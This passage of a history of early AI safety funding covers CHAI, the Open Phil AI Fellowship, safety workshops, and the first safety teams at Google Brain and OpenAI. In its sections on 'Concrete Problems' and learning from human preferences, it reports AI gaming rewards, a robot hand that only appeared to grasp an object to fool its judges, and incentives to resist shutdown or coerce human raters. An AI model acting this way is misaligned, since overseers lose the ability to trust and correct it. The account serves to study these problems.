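Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the outcome of its prediction. The part about reputation probably came true, since it required only one favorable advisor and CHAI's researchers had by then published at several of the most selective AI conferences. The part about spending is harder to judge. If Open Philanthropy paid its grant evenly, CHAI needed almost $900,000 a year from elsewhere for that part to come true.

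The forecast was also a limited test of the grant's success. Spending measures only whether a center has grown, and the advisors came from the same small group that Open Philanthropy consulted about its other grants. A forecast of how many new researchers had entered the field would have been closer to the grant's purpose.

### Renewals

In November 2019 Open Philanthropy added $200,000 over two years for graduate students and postdocs, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. The main renewal, in January 2021, was $11,955,246 over five years, a figure updated in April 2024, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. This came to about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the original rate but only a third of the $7 million Russell had once imagined.

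CHAI remained heavily dependent on Open Philanthropy. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy had given it over $17.1 million by June 2022. The next largest donor listed, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had given nearly $780,000.

By September 2020 CHAI had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty members, about 25 PhD students and a staff of five. Its researchers sent their papers mostly to mainstream AI and robotics conferences to reach people outside the small safety community. Russell also added the new approach to the 2020 edition of his textbook, which almost 1,500 universities used. This may have introduced more students to AI safety than the center could train, though Russell could have revised the textbook without the center.

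### Where CHAI's researchers went

CHAI's reports from 2020, 2022 and 2023 together name 12 people who moved on to new positions.

| Researcher | Finished at Berkeley | Next position |
|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | 2017 | Faculty, Stanford |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | 2019 | Waymo for a year, then faculty, Princeton |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2020–2021 | Faculty, MIT |
| Karthika Mohan | 2020–2021 | Faculty, Oregon State |
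| Rohin Shah | 2020–2021 | DeepMind |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | 2021 | Postdoc, Cornell Tech |
| Vael Gates | 2021 | Postdoc, Stanford |
| Thanard Kurutach | 2021 | Cruise, a self-driving car company |
| Andrea Bajcsy | 2022–2023 | Faculty, Carnegie Mellon |
| Michael Dennis | 2022–2023 | DeepMind |
| Adam Gleave | 2022–2023 | FAR.ai, a new AI safety research company |
| Paria Rashidinejad | 2022–2023 | Postdoc, Berkeley |

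Five of the 12 became professors and could train their own students. CHAI believed Hadfield-Menell was the first person hired by a major university after giving a job talk about the risks of misaligned AI. If so, he had overcome one of the obstacles that kept academics out of the field in 2014.

The list overstates what the center achieved by itself. Sadigh came from another professor's laboratory and finished a year after the center opened. Fisac became interested through a course that Russell and Dragan taught in spring 2016, before the grant. Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, counts six new PhDs between July 2020 and December 2021, but one of them, Mohan, had completed a postdoc. Some of these students would probably have done similar research at Berkeley anyway.

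### Research after 2020 and the center in 2025 and 2026

CHAI's interests widened as it grew. In 2020 Russell called the interaction of many independent AI systems a major, understudied source of risk and planned to make it a significant part of future research. Later projects studied attacks on deep learning and the effects of social media recommendations. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) describes how CHAI researchers beat a superhuman Go program with a strategy that no human player would fall for. In October 2022 CHAI used National Science Foundation money to hold its first government-funded workshop, on AI systems that engineers could prove were safe.

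In 2025 CHAI was still recruiting through Berkeley's PhD program. CHAI's *Our People* lists Emma Pierson, an assistant professor of computer science, as taking new students that fall. The center held its tenth annual workshop from 4 to 7 June 2026 in Pacific Grove, California, and planned to invite about 250 people, compared with 30 participants in 2017. CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) calls for posters in 15 research areas. One area covers both human-AI collaboration and assistance games, the current name for cooperative games between people and machines. The others include AI governance, cooperation among several AI systems, and guardrails for language models, which can protect against misuse as well as accidents.

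## Fellowships and workshops for new researchers

Open Philanthropy's grants to professors also supported students, but the professors decided whom to hire. One aim of Percy Liang's grant at Stanford was to build what Open Philanthropy called "a pipeline for younger researchers". In 2018 Open Philanthropy began to choose and pay PhD students itself, through the Open Phil AI Fellowship. Workshops at machine learning conferences had begun introducing newcomers to the subject in 2016.

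### Terms of the AI fellowship

In May 2018 Open Philanthropy chose seven AI fellows from more than 180 applicants. According to *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*, the organization looked for people with academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of their research.

The Open Phil AI Fellowship provided a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 in research support, and tuition and fees each year through the fifth year of the PhD, according to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020). Full-time students in any country could apply. Bergal (2021), in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, also welcomed students who already had funding but liked the program's mission and community. Many PhD students live on a professor's grant and work on whatever that grant is for, but a fellow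 could change subject without finding a new source of income.

Open Philanthropy's fellows did not have to work on safety. The 2020 competition was open to any AI research topic, and fellows had a "broad mandate" to decide which work was most valuable. Open Philanthropy planned to bring them together once or twice a year to discuss their research and meet others with similar interests.

Applicants could still see which topics Open Philanthropy favored. It grouped most of its example topics under three headings on a later version of the program's web page. Reward learning, which CHAI also studied, covers getting a system to learn what people want. Reliability means performing well on inputs unlike the training data, and interpretability means being able to see how a model reaches its decisions. The examples came from the technical advisors and other researchers, and Open Philanthropy warned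 that its reading list probably leaned toward deep learning and people it had talked to.

These topics mostly concern accidents, although reliability also covers inputs designed to manipulate a system. A student who wanted to study rivalry between AI companies could apply, but none of the three headings covered similar work.

### Five classes of fellows

The totals below are Open Philanthropy's estimates, which changed with tuition costs and exchange rates.

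| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Total | Average per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | More than 180 | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | More than 175 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | More than 380 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | 397 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | Not stated | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

Some of these figures differ from earlier ones. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* puts the first class at $1,135,000, and Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* lists five fellows and $1,300,000. Open Philanthropy later reduced the 2021 class to four.

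The program supported 40 students for about $8.7 million, roughly half of what Open Philanthropy had given CHAI by June 2022. Under the 2020 terms, five full years would have cost at least $250,000 per student before tuition. The average for 2018 was lower, probably because several members of that class were already partway through their degrees.

Competition became much harder. Nearly 4% of applicants won a place in 2018, but only 1% did in 2021.

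### The first two classes

Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* and its announcement for 2018 describe what each fellow was studying when selected.

| Class | Fellow | University | Topic at selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Aditi Raghunathan | Stanford | Provably reliable and fair machine learning, especially against adversaries |
| 2018 | Chris Maddison | Oxford | Inference and optimization for large, expressive models |
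| 2018 | Felix Berkenkamp | ETH Zurich | Robots that learn safely in uncertain surroundings |
| 2018 | Jon Gauthier | MIT | Models of how people acquire and understand language |
| 2018 | Michael Janner | Berkeley | Flexible problem-solving in machines |
| 2018 | Noam Brown | Carnegie Mellon | Strategic reasoning with hidden information |
| 2018 | Ruth Fong | Oxford | Explaining the internal representations of neural networks |
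| 2019 | Aidan Gomez | Oxford | Scaling neural networks toward trillions of parameters; risks of applications |
| 2019 | Andrew Ilyas | MIT | Robust and reliable learning systems |
| 2019 | Julius Adebayo | MIT | Provable methods for privacy, fairness and robustness |
| 2019 | Lydia T. Liu | Berkeley | Theory of reliable machine learning with good long-term social effects |
| 2019 | Max Simchowitz | Berkeley | Learning problems that unfold over time |
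| 2019 | Pratyusha Kalluri | Stanford | Conceptual reasoning in models; interpretability |
| 2019 | Siddharth Karamcheti | Stanford | Agents that understand language, work with people and act safely |
| 2019 | Smitha Milli | Berkeley | Learning what people want despite irrational or strategic behavior |

On a generous reading, nine of the 15 were already working on reliability, safety, interpretability or value alignment. The other six were Maddison, Gauthier, Janner, Brown, Gomez and Simchowitz. Open Philanthropy therefore followed its stated policy on topics, at least when it chose these students.

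The announcements do not cover the fellows' later careers. Among the better-known fellows, Raghunathan became a professor at Carnegie Mellon and Maddison at the University of Toronto, while Brown joined OpenAI and Gomez co-founded Cohere, a company that builds language models for businesses. These four are not a representative sample, and it is hard to tell from a job title whether someone works on safety, because people in either kind of job may work on it full-time or not at all.

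The table lists the fellows Open Philanthropy selected, but it doesn't measure the program's effect. Before his award, Brown had created Libratus, the first AI to defeat top humans at no-limit poker. Maddison was already a research scientist at DeepMind and had been a founding member of its AlphaGo project. Liu already held a fellowship from Microsoft. Brown and Maddison would almost certainly have had research careers without the fellowship, so the program could mainly have influenced their choice of research topics.

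A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection. If both groups did about the same amount of safety research five years later, the fellowship probably changed little. Open Philanthropy had hundreds of applicants each year, enough to try this, although 40 fellows would give only a rough answer.

### Changes up to 2022

Later fellows were more likely to describe their work in the language of AI safety. None of the seven descriptions in the 2018 class uses "align" or "aligned" for the goal of the research, compared with one of eight in 2019 and seven of eleven in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class*. This is partly because the word had become more common, but the topics had also moved closer to safety. Lauro Langosco at Cambridge, for example, gave AI alignment as his main interest, and Johannes Treutlein, who was about to start at Berkeley,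 was studying how to make a model's objective hold up in unfamiliar situations.

The Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five fellows in 2022, which helps explain that year's low average. The 2022 class appears to have been the last, though Open Philanthropy does not seem to have announced or explained an end to the program. Fellows already selected could continue. Cassidy Laidlaw of Berkeley postponed the start of his award until 2023.

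### The 2016 workshop on reliable machine learning

On 23 June 2016 Jacob Steinhardt, then a Stanford PhD student, ran a workshop called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in New York. Such workshops are usually one-day meetings with invited talks and short papers, held alongside the main conference. His co-organizers were Tom Dietterich, Percy Liang, Adrian Weller, and Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of MIRI. The 2015 grant program supported the workshop and had given awards to Steinhardt, Dietterich, Liang and Weller.

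Steinhardt (2016) asked in his call for papers, *CfP*, how anyone could be confident that a system that had performed well in the past would continue to do so on new or hostile inputs. The call covered robustness to such inputs, adaptation to large changes in the environment, and ways for people to monitor a system and intervene. Its examples were self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants. It mentioned the long run only in the phrase "robust and beneficial in the long run", which echoes the 2015 open letter. Researchers with no interest in superintelligence could comfortably submit papers.

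Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, lists some of the questions participants discussed:

- how to estimate cause and effect from medical records when nobody has run an experiment;
- how to train classifiers to withstand attacks on their training or test data;
- how to make reinforcement learning agents avoid risk when their model of the world may be wrong;
- how to guarantee that a learned policy meets requirements about the order of events, for instance that a robot always recharges before its battery runs out.

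They also discussed engineering practices, such as having a "red team" deliberately corrupt data to find weaknesses.

Liang thought a research community was "coalescing nicely" around these questions and that the work was excellent. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, attributes the same words to Dietterich, so the two reports count as one opinion. Open Philanthropy also thought the workshop had helped build the field. All this praise came from organizers or a funder that employed Steinhardt as a technical advisor. The workshop was also a small part of the conference. ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016) lists 12 workshops for that day, on subjects from privacy to music recommendation.

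### Later workshops and a colloquium

Steinhardt ran a second workshop under the same name on 9 December 2016 in Barcelona, at Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, now NeurIPS), another leading machine learning conference. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of CHAI and David Duvenaud of Toronto joined Steinhardt, Liang and Weller as organizers. This time Open Philanthropy sponsored the workshop directly, along with two Cambridge centers.

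Steinhardt's second call for papers (2016), for the Barcelona meeting, added awareness, meaning a system's ability to recognize when it can no longer make reliable predictions, and value learning, including how a system should act when it is uncertain about its own objective. The NeurIPS abstract, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, includes awareness but leaves out value learning.

The invited speakers nevertheless covered both. CHAI's Anca Dragan gave a talk titled *Learning Reliable Objectives* (Dragan, 2016). In *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, Goodfellow discussed inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a model, and how to train models to resist them. Zinkevich (2016) took a more practical approach in *Rules for Reliable Machine Learning*, and the computer security researcher Doug Tygar also spoke. A panel discussed the difficulties of making machine learning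 reliable in practice.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), one of the workshop's sponsors, counted 29 papers. CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* argues that regular workshops make safety part of the wider field and give researchers somewhere to publish. The chance to publish mattered most to students, who needed publications and had few places to submit safety work. But workshop papers carry less weight than main conference papers, so the workshops only partly met that need.

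The format suited problems that a speaker could explain in half an hour and other researchers could test on shared data. One example is a paper by Khani and colleagues on translating ordinary questions into a formal language, which Liang presented at another ICML workshop on the day of the New York meeting. Under certain assumptions, the system would either give the right answer or abstain, and the team tested it on a standard set of questions about US geography. A rival team could try to answer more of the questions without making a mistake. MIRI's more abstract work would be much harder to explain at such an event.

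MIRI and FHI tried a longer format at MIRI's offices in Berkeley from 27 May to 17 June 2016, with lectures, discussions and joint work on possible projects. According to MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*, the program still focused on "technical questions that appear tractable today". The extra time could have helped with harder conceptual problems, but few students can spend three weeks on a subject they are only curious about.

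Dietterich spoke at the colloquium in May, co-organized the ICML workshop in June and, five days later, spoke at a White House workshop in Pittsburgh on safe AI. Carnegie Mellon University, the host, announced presenters from DARPA, the National Security Council, Google and Uber, among others. His schedule shows how quickly the subject reached new audiences and how few senior researchers were available to present it.

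Workshops continued at the major conferences. About 100 people attended one on safe machine learning in 2019, according to the Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019). The program covered policy as well as algorithms, and included a proposal by Clark and Hadfield for governments to make AI developers buy regulatory services from licensed private firms.

### Loose or tight conditions for students

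The AI fellowship largely chose the strongest students and let them pick their topics. Open Philanthropy also gave Berkeley $1,111,000 over three years for Steinhardt, by then a professor there, to fund students already committed to safety. It tied this grant to safety work and named robustness, value learning and the aggregation of people's preferences among the areas the students would work on.

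Loose conditions make sense when nobody knows which research will prove useful. They also attract students who would not yet call themselves safety researchers, whom a growing field needs. The danger is that an applicant can easily claim to be interested in the long-term effects of AI, receive five years of support, and write the thesis she had already planned. This would break no rule, so a funder that checks only whether fellows follow the terms would not notice. To detect it, the funder would have to compare her papers from before and after the award, and see whether she kept working on safety once the money ended.

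Tight conditions make it more likely that the money pays for safety research, but the field may become a small, closed group. Students then study what the funder counts as safety, and those with other ideas go elsewhere. Warning signs would be fellows who all come from a few laboratories, cite mainly one another and find jobs only with organizations funded by the same donor.

The fellowship showed some of these signs despite its loose conditions. Thirteen of the first 15 fellows were at Stanford, Berkeley, MIT or Oxford. At least five of the eleven 2022 fellows had studied, worked or interned at CHAI, which Open Philanthropy also funded. This may be because CHAI was one of the few places where a student could get experience in the subject. The growth in applications also suggests that outsiders still thought it worth applying, but the program could still have favored people its advisors already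 knew.

As a compromise, a funder could require evidence of commitment before the award and leave fellows free afterward. Workshops could help, because submitting a paper on reliability is better evidence of interest than only writing about it in an application. This rule would favor students whose supervisors already encouraged safety research, so the funder would still need to reserve some places for people from other laboratories.

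## The first safety teams at Google Brain and OpenAI

Fellowships and grants gave safety researchers a few years of income at a university. In 2015 and 2016 a handful of people began working on safety as employees of large AI laboratories instead. The first were at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group in California, and at OpenAI, which started as a nonprofit. These jobs gave researchers access to powerful computers and to colleagues building the most advanced systems of the time, but also made them dependent on employers whose main work was making AI more capable.

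### An informal group at Google Brain

Dario Amodei has a doctorate in physics and helped lead the development of Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system, according to 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017). In the summer of 2015, while still at Baidu, he sat on the review panel of the Future of Life Institute's grant program. By September 2016 he had left Google Brain for OpenAI, so he spent about a year at Google at most. His main collaborators on safety there were Chris Olah, who studied what happens inside neural networks, and Dan Mané.

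Google Brain's safety group in this period seems to have been a few employees whose managers let them spend part of their time on the subject, rather than a formal team. Google's announcement of the group's main paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah 2016), mentions no such team. AI Impacts' estimate of at most 1.5 full-time equivalents at the end of 2016 also fits this description.

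Related work continued after Amodei left. In 2017, Olah and two colleagues published a method for generating images that strongly activate a chosen part of a neural network, which helps researchers see what that part detects. Ian Goodfellow returned to Google Brain from OpenAI that year and continued his research on adversarial examples. Tom Brown, another former OpenAI employee, worked with Mané and others on a printed sticker that made image classifiers output "toaster". Interpretability and robustness were already respectable topics in machine learning, so they didn't need a safety team to justify them. But without such a team, no one has to keep the safety agenda going when its main advocate leaves.

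### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Many AI researchers in 2016 still resisted public discussion of long-term risks. Conn (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, recalls watching all four White House symposia on AI that summer and hearing researchers repeatedly insist that the talks should cover only short-term issues. In June, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave such researchers a way to work on safety without taking a position on superintelligence.

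The paper has six authors. Amodei, Olah and Mané worked at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy, and Christiano's award of about $50,000 from the 2015 program helped pay for his work on the paper. The people acknowledged for helpful discussions include Holden Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead and Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy.

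Amodei and colleagues define an accident as unintended harm from a technical error, which can be a wrong objective, carelessness about the learning process or another mistake in implementing the machine learning. The fatal Uber crash of 2018 fits this definition poorly because commercial pressure was one of its causes.

In the first two of the five problems, the designer has written down the wrong objective. In the third, the designer knows the right objective, but checking it often is impractical. In the last two, the objective is right, but the system behaves badly because of how or where it learned. A fictional robot that cleans offices illustrates all five.

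| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | Experiment proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route | Move a block past vases that stand in new places each time, with no explicit instruction to avoid them |
| Reward hacking | Shut off its vision so that it sees no mess | Give agents a way to distort their own perception and train them not to use it |
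| Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone along with the candy wrappers, because it can rarely ask the owners | Show the agent its reward in only 10% of attempts |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Build a set of toy worlds with many kinds of avoidable disaster |
| Distributional shift | Use methods it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | Train a speech recognizer that knows when noise or an accent makes it unreliable |

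A designer can deduct reward when a robot breaks a vase, but an office holds too many fragile things to list. Amodei and colleagues therefore consider a general penalty for changing the environment. If the penalty depends on how far the room is from its original state, the robot also has a reason to undo changes that people make. The penalty can avoid this by comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot carrying a heavy box. Another option is to penalize the robot's influence over its surroundings. The best-known measure of influence counts how many different outcomes an agent can choose between, so a button that cuts power to a million homes gives the agent only one bit of influence.

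Reward hacking often starts with a measure that works until someone optimizes it. If cleaning well takes a lot of bleach, a designer might reward a cleaning robot for using bleach, and the robot could then pour it down the drain. Something similar had already happened when researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design a timekeeping circuit and got a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Possible defenses include using several different rewards at once and adding "trip wires", which are deliberate weaknesses that trigger a shutdown if the agent exploits them. Amodei and colleagues concede that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize the trip wire and misbehave somewhere else.

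For scalable oversight, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes letting an agent see its true reward only occasionally and learn which more easily observed signs predict it. Visible dirt, for example, is a fairly good predictor of whether the user will think the room is clean. The paper adds that a good method would probably be useful for reinforcement learning in general, whatever its value for safety.

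Safe exploration already had a large literature. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but such rules protect only against dangers that someone anticipated. Amodei knew distributional shift from speech recognition. A system trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its mistakes.

Amodei and colleagues briefly list six other topics near the end of their paper: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. Misuse appears as "abuse", with the example of a criminal who trains a system to break into websites. The closest topic to structural risk is policy, by which they mean predicting and responding to the economic and social consequences of machine learning. They say all six are urgent and have great promise, but propose no experiments for them. They also avoid arguments about superintelligence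 because they think extreme scenarios can lead to imprecise speculation. They mention an agent's incentive to prevent its own shutdown only in passing.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that research on practical problems in existing systems should help against both near-term and long-term risks. That holds only if the problems of powerful systems resemble those of weak ones. One of the paper's own examples suggests a limit. If an agent's reward depends on a human's judgment, a sufficiently capable agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person to get more of it. Researchers could not test a defense against such coercion on a simple agent, such as one that moves blocks past vases.

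In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain* (2016), Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called the paper a milestone. According to OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), many machine learning researchers had wondered how much safety research was possible at the time. The experiments in the table above were a direct answer, since a graduate student could begin most of them within weeks.

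Karnofsky (2016) recommended *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* both as evidence that the risks were tractable and as a guide to the research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. The paper therefore served as an informal request for proposals, written largely by advisors who would also help judge the applications. Applicants who chose one of its five problems knew that the reviewers considered it important, while those who wanted to study arms races or misuse had no comparable list. Publishing the list gave accident research another advantage in the competition for money, although the advisors may only have written down preferences they already held.

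### The founding of OpenAI

OpenAI's founders announced the laboratory on 11 December 2015. In their statement, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), they promised to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, free from any need to make a financial return. They wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Ilya Sutskever, a former Google researcher, became research director, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, became chief technology officer.

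Fortune (2015) lists Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel, Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston, Amazon's cloud computing business and Infosys among OpenAI's donors. It puts their donations at $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction over the next few years. Musk gave only about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, AP reported from the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI.

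At the trial, Musk and OpenAI also gave competing accounts of why OpenAI exists. *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026) reports Musk's testimony that he wanted a counterweight to Google because its co-founder Larry Page did not care enough about AI safety. OpenAI's lawyer replied that Musk had pushed for a for-profit structure and left when he could not have full control. Both sides had a strong interest in their version and were describing events a decade old. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

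An email that OpenAI later published is evidence that safety concerned its founders from the start. On 20 November 2015, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and that researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. The plan restricted releases but did not require research on how to make the technology safe.

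### The first safety researchers at OpenAI

Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016. The forum post *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* quotes Altman thanking him in December 2020 for the past four and a half years. OpenAI's staff announcement in summer 2016 introduced him by citing his work on speech recognition and "Concrete Problems".

Brockman's earlier *Team update* introduces Christiano as a Berkeley PhD student who had written extensively about AI safety and won prizes for theoretical computer science. OpenAI's *Team update* from about January 2017 lists him among former interns who had become full-time employees. It also lists Tom Brown and Alex Ray, who both worked on the first large safety project, as new staff.

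OpenAI then had 45 people, and AI Impacts estimated that at most 1.5 full-time researchers, about 3% of the staff, worked on safety, so one or two departures could have ended the team.

Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI's biggest breakup* reports that an intern named Joshua Achiam challenged Musk over AI safety at an OpenAI company meeting, and Musk called him a "jackass". Amodei, then a team lead for AI safety, helped present Achiam with a golden trophy shaped like a donkey's backside. In 2026, when Achiam was OpenAI's chief futurist, the judge let the jury see a photograph of the trophy but not the trophy itself, according to the article.

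The first agenda of OpenAI's safety team centered on the goals given to AI systems. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that OpenAI called representative of the team's work, argues that one step toward safe AI is to remove the need for people to write these goals by hand. A simple substitute for a complicated goal, or a small mistake in the goal, can lead to dangerous behavior. The team wanted people to judge a system's behavior and the system to infer the goal from those judgments. This approach closely follows the proposal on scalable oversight in "Concrete Problems."

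### Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences

The result was *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project with DeepMind, which already had a dedicated safety team. Amodei was a coauthor. The project addressed tasks that people can recognize but cannot easily demonstrate or define, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. Few people could steer the robot's joints through a backflip, and a formula to reward one is hard to write, but anyone can see which of two attempts looks more like a flip.

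Training repeats three processes, which run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its behavior to earn more predicted reward.
2. The software picks pairs of video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. A neural network, the reward model, adjusts its predictions to fit all the choices so far.

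The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip. Let R(A) and R(B) be the totals for clips A and B. The model's probability that the person will prefer A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))].

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. If R(A) is 2 and R(B) is 1, the probability is about 73%, and if R(A) is 4, it rises to about 95%. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

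To fit the model, the software minimizes the sum over all comparisons of

−μ(A) log P(A preferred to B) − μ(B) log P(B preferred to A).

Here μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0 if the person chose A, and both are 0.5 if the person called the clips equal. If A's total is 2 and B's is 1, choosing A adds 0.31 to the sum and choosing B adds 1.31, so the model changes more when the person makes the choice it gave the lower probability.

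People also make careless mistakes, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers are random, so the predicted probability that a person prefers a given clip never goes above 95%. They trained three reward models, averaged their predictions and asked people mostly about pairs on which the three disagreed. This was meant to save effort, though on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

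| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most games; some matched or beat training on the score |
| Backflips | 900 | Robot repeatedly flipped and landed upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Two-legged robot learned to do it |
| Keeping level with other cars in a racing game | 1,300 | Worked much of the time; changes of scenery confused the agent |

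In the first two sets of tasks, the agent never saw the true reward, though the researchers used it to measure performance. For most of these tasks, the judges were contractors who had read only a sentence or two about the goal. They took three to five seconds per comparison, and each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The last three tasks had no true reward, so the researchers judged the clips themselves and checked whether the agent did what they wanted.

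Agents trained on human feedback sometimes outperformed agents trained on the official reward. In the racing game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes a car, so it gets little reward to learn from. The contractors tended to favor any progress toward overtaking, which gave the agent more feedback to learn from. In Q*bert, however, the short clips were confusing, and the agent never got past the first level. The robotics results with human judges come from a single run per task, so small differences between methods mean little.

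Two failures matter more for safety. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips, and people had to keep giving feedback to correct it. OpenAI describes a second case, in which a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by drawing thick lines to help the judges see depth. Someone had to notice the trick first, which would be harder if the judges did not understand what the agent was doing.

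Christiano and colleagues described their method as a special case of the cooperative games CHAI had proposed a year earlier, one in which the person can communicate only by stating preferences. The method left out the theory's broader account of teaching, but it worked with deep learning.

The experiments were also cheap. Computing for one Atari run cost about $25, and 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. A university group with a small grant could have afforded many runs, though it might not have had engineers to build the system. The 2015 program excluded computing facilities, but the cost of computing was less of a barrier to this line of research than that exclusion might suggest.

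Learning from human preferences became one of the most commercially important results of early safety research. OpenAI later used it to train language models to follow instructions, including the ones behind ChatGPT. This made the models less likely to produce harmful answers and much more attractive as products. "Concrete Problems" had correctly predicted that oversight methods would be useful apart from safety, and that broader usefulness makes it harder to count such work as purely safety research.

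### The $30 million grant

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed something larger. In March 2017, it announced a grant of $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend on any of its work (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other member. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

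Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the sum was more than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy's earlier grants to CHAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute came to about $7.3 million.

Open Philanthropy said that the case for its grant to OpenAI depended more on the partnership than on what the money would buy. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have much more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also found it hard to plan for events more than ten years away, and hoped that working closely with a leading laboratory would help it respond to whatever happened. Technical advisors had largely shaped its view that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two laboratories best placed to influence the outcome.

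Two of those advisors, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy disclosed this and that both men shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's staff reviewed the public explanation of the grant before it was published. These ties probably made cooperation easier, as Open Philanthropy argued, but they also made independent opinions especially valuable for a grant of this size. Open Philanthropy also consulted other organizations, including AI laboratories and safety groups.

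Critics have objected that the grant helped speed up the technology it was meant to make safer. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing AI, and the grant's terms did not reserve the money for safety. Open Philanthropy had also disagreed with OpenAI's original emphasis on distributing AI broadly, since preventing misuse or accidents might require keeping some discoveries secret, but by 2017 it no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

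The objection is stronger if OpenAI needed the money. Open Philanthropy noted that OpenAI had significant other funding, which suggests that its research would have continued without the grant. The $30 million grant looks minor compared with the advertised $1 billion, but substantial compared with the $38 million that Musk actually gave in about a year and a half. His donations ended two months after Open Philanthropy announced the grant. The amount Musk gave makes it harder to argue that the grant had almost no effect on OpenAI's growth.

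Hoffman instead argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have traded a board seat for something else, most obviously approval from a major safety funder. On this view, the grant could do harm even if it funded no additional research, because it could encourage researchers worried about AI to join a laboratory that advanced it. Open Philanthropy saw some of the same effect as a benefit, because it wanted safety work to gain legitimacy and offer better careers.

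A restricted grant for OpenAI's safety team would have answered part of the criticism by making the purpose clear and giving Open Philanthropy something specific to check. But OpenAI could still have moved its own money from safety to other research, and a smaller restricted grant might not have come with a board seat.

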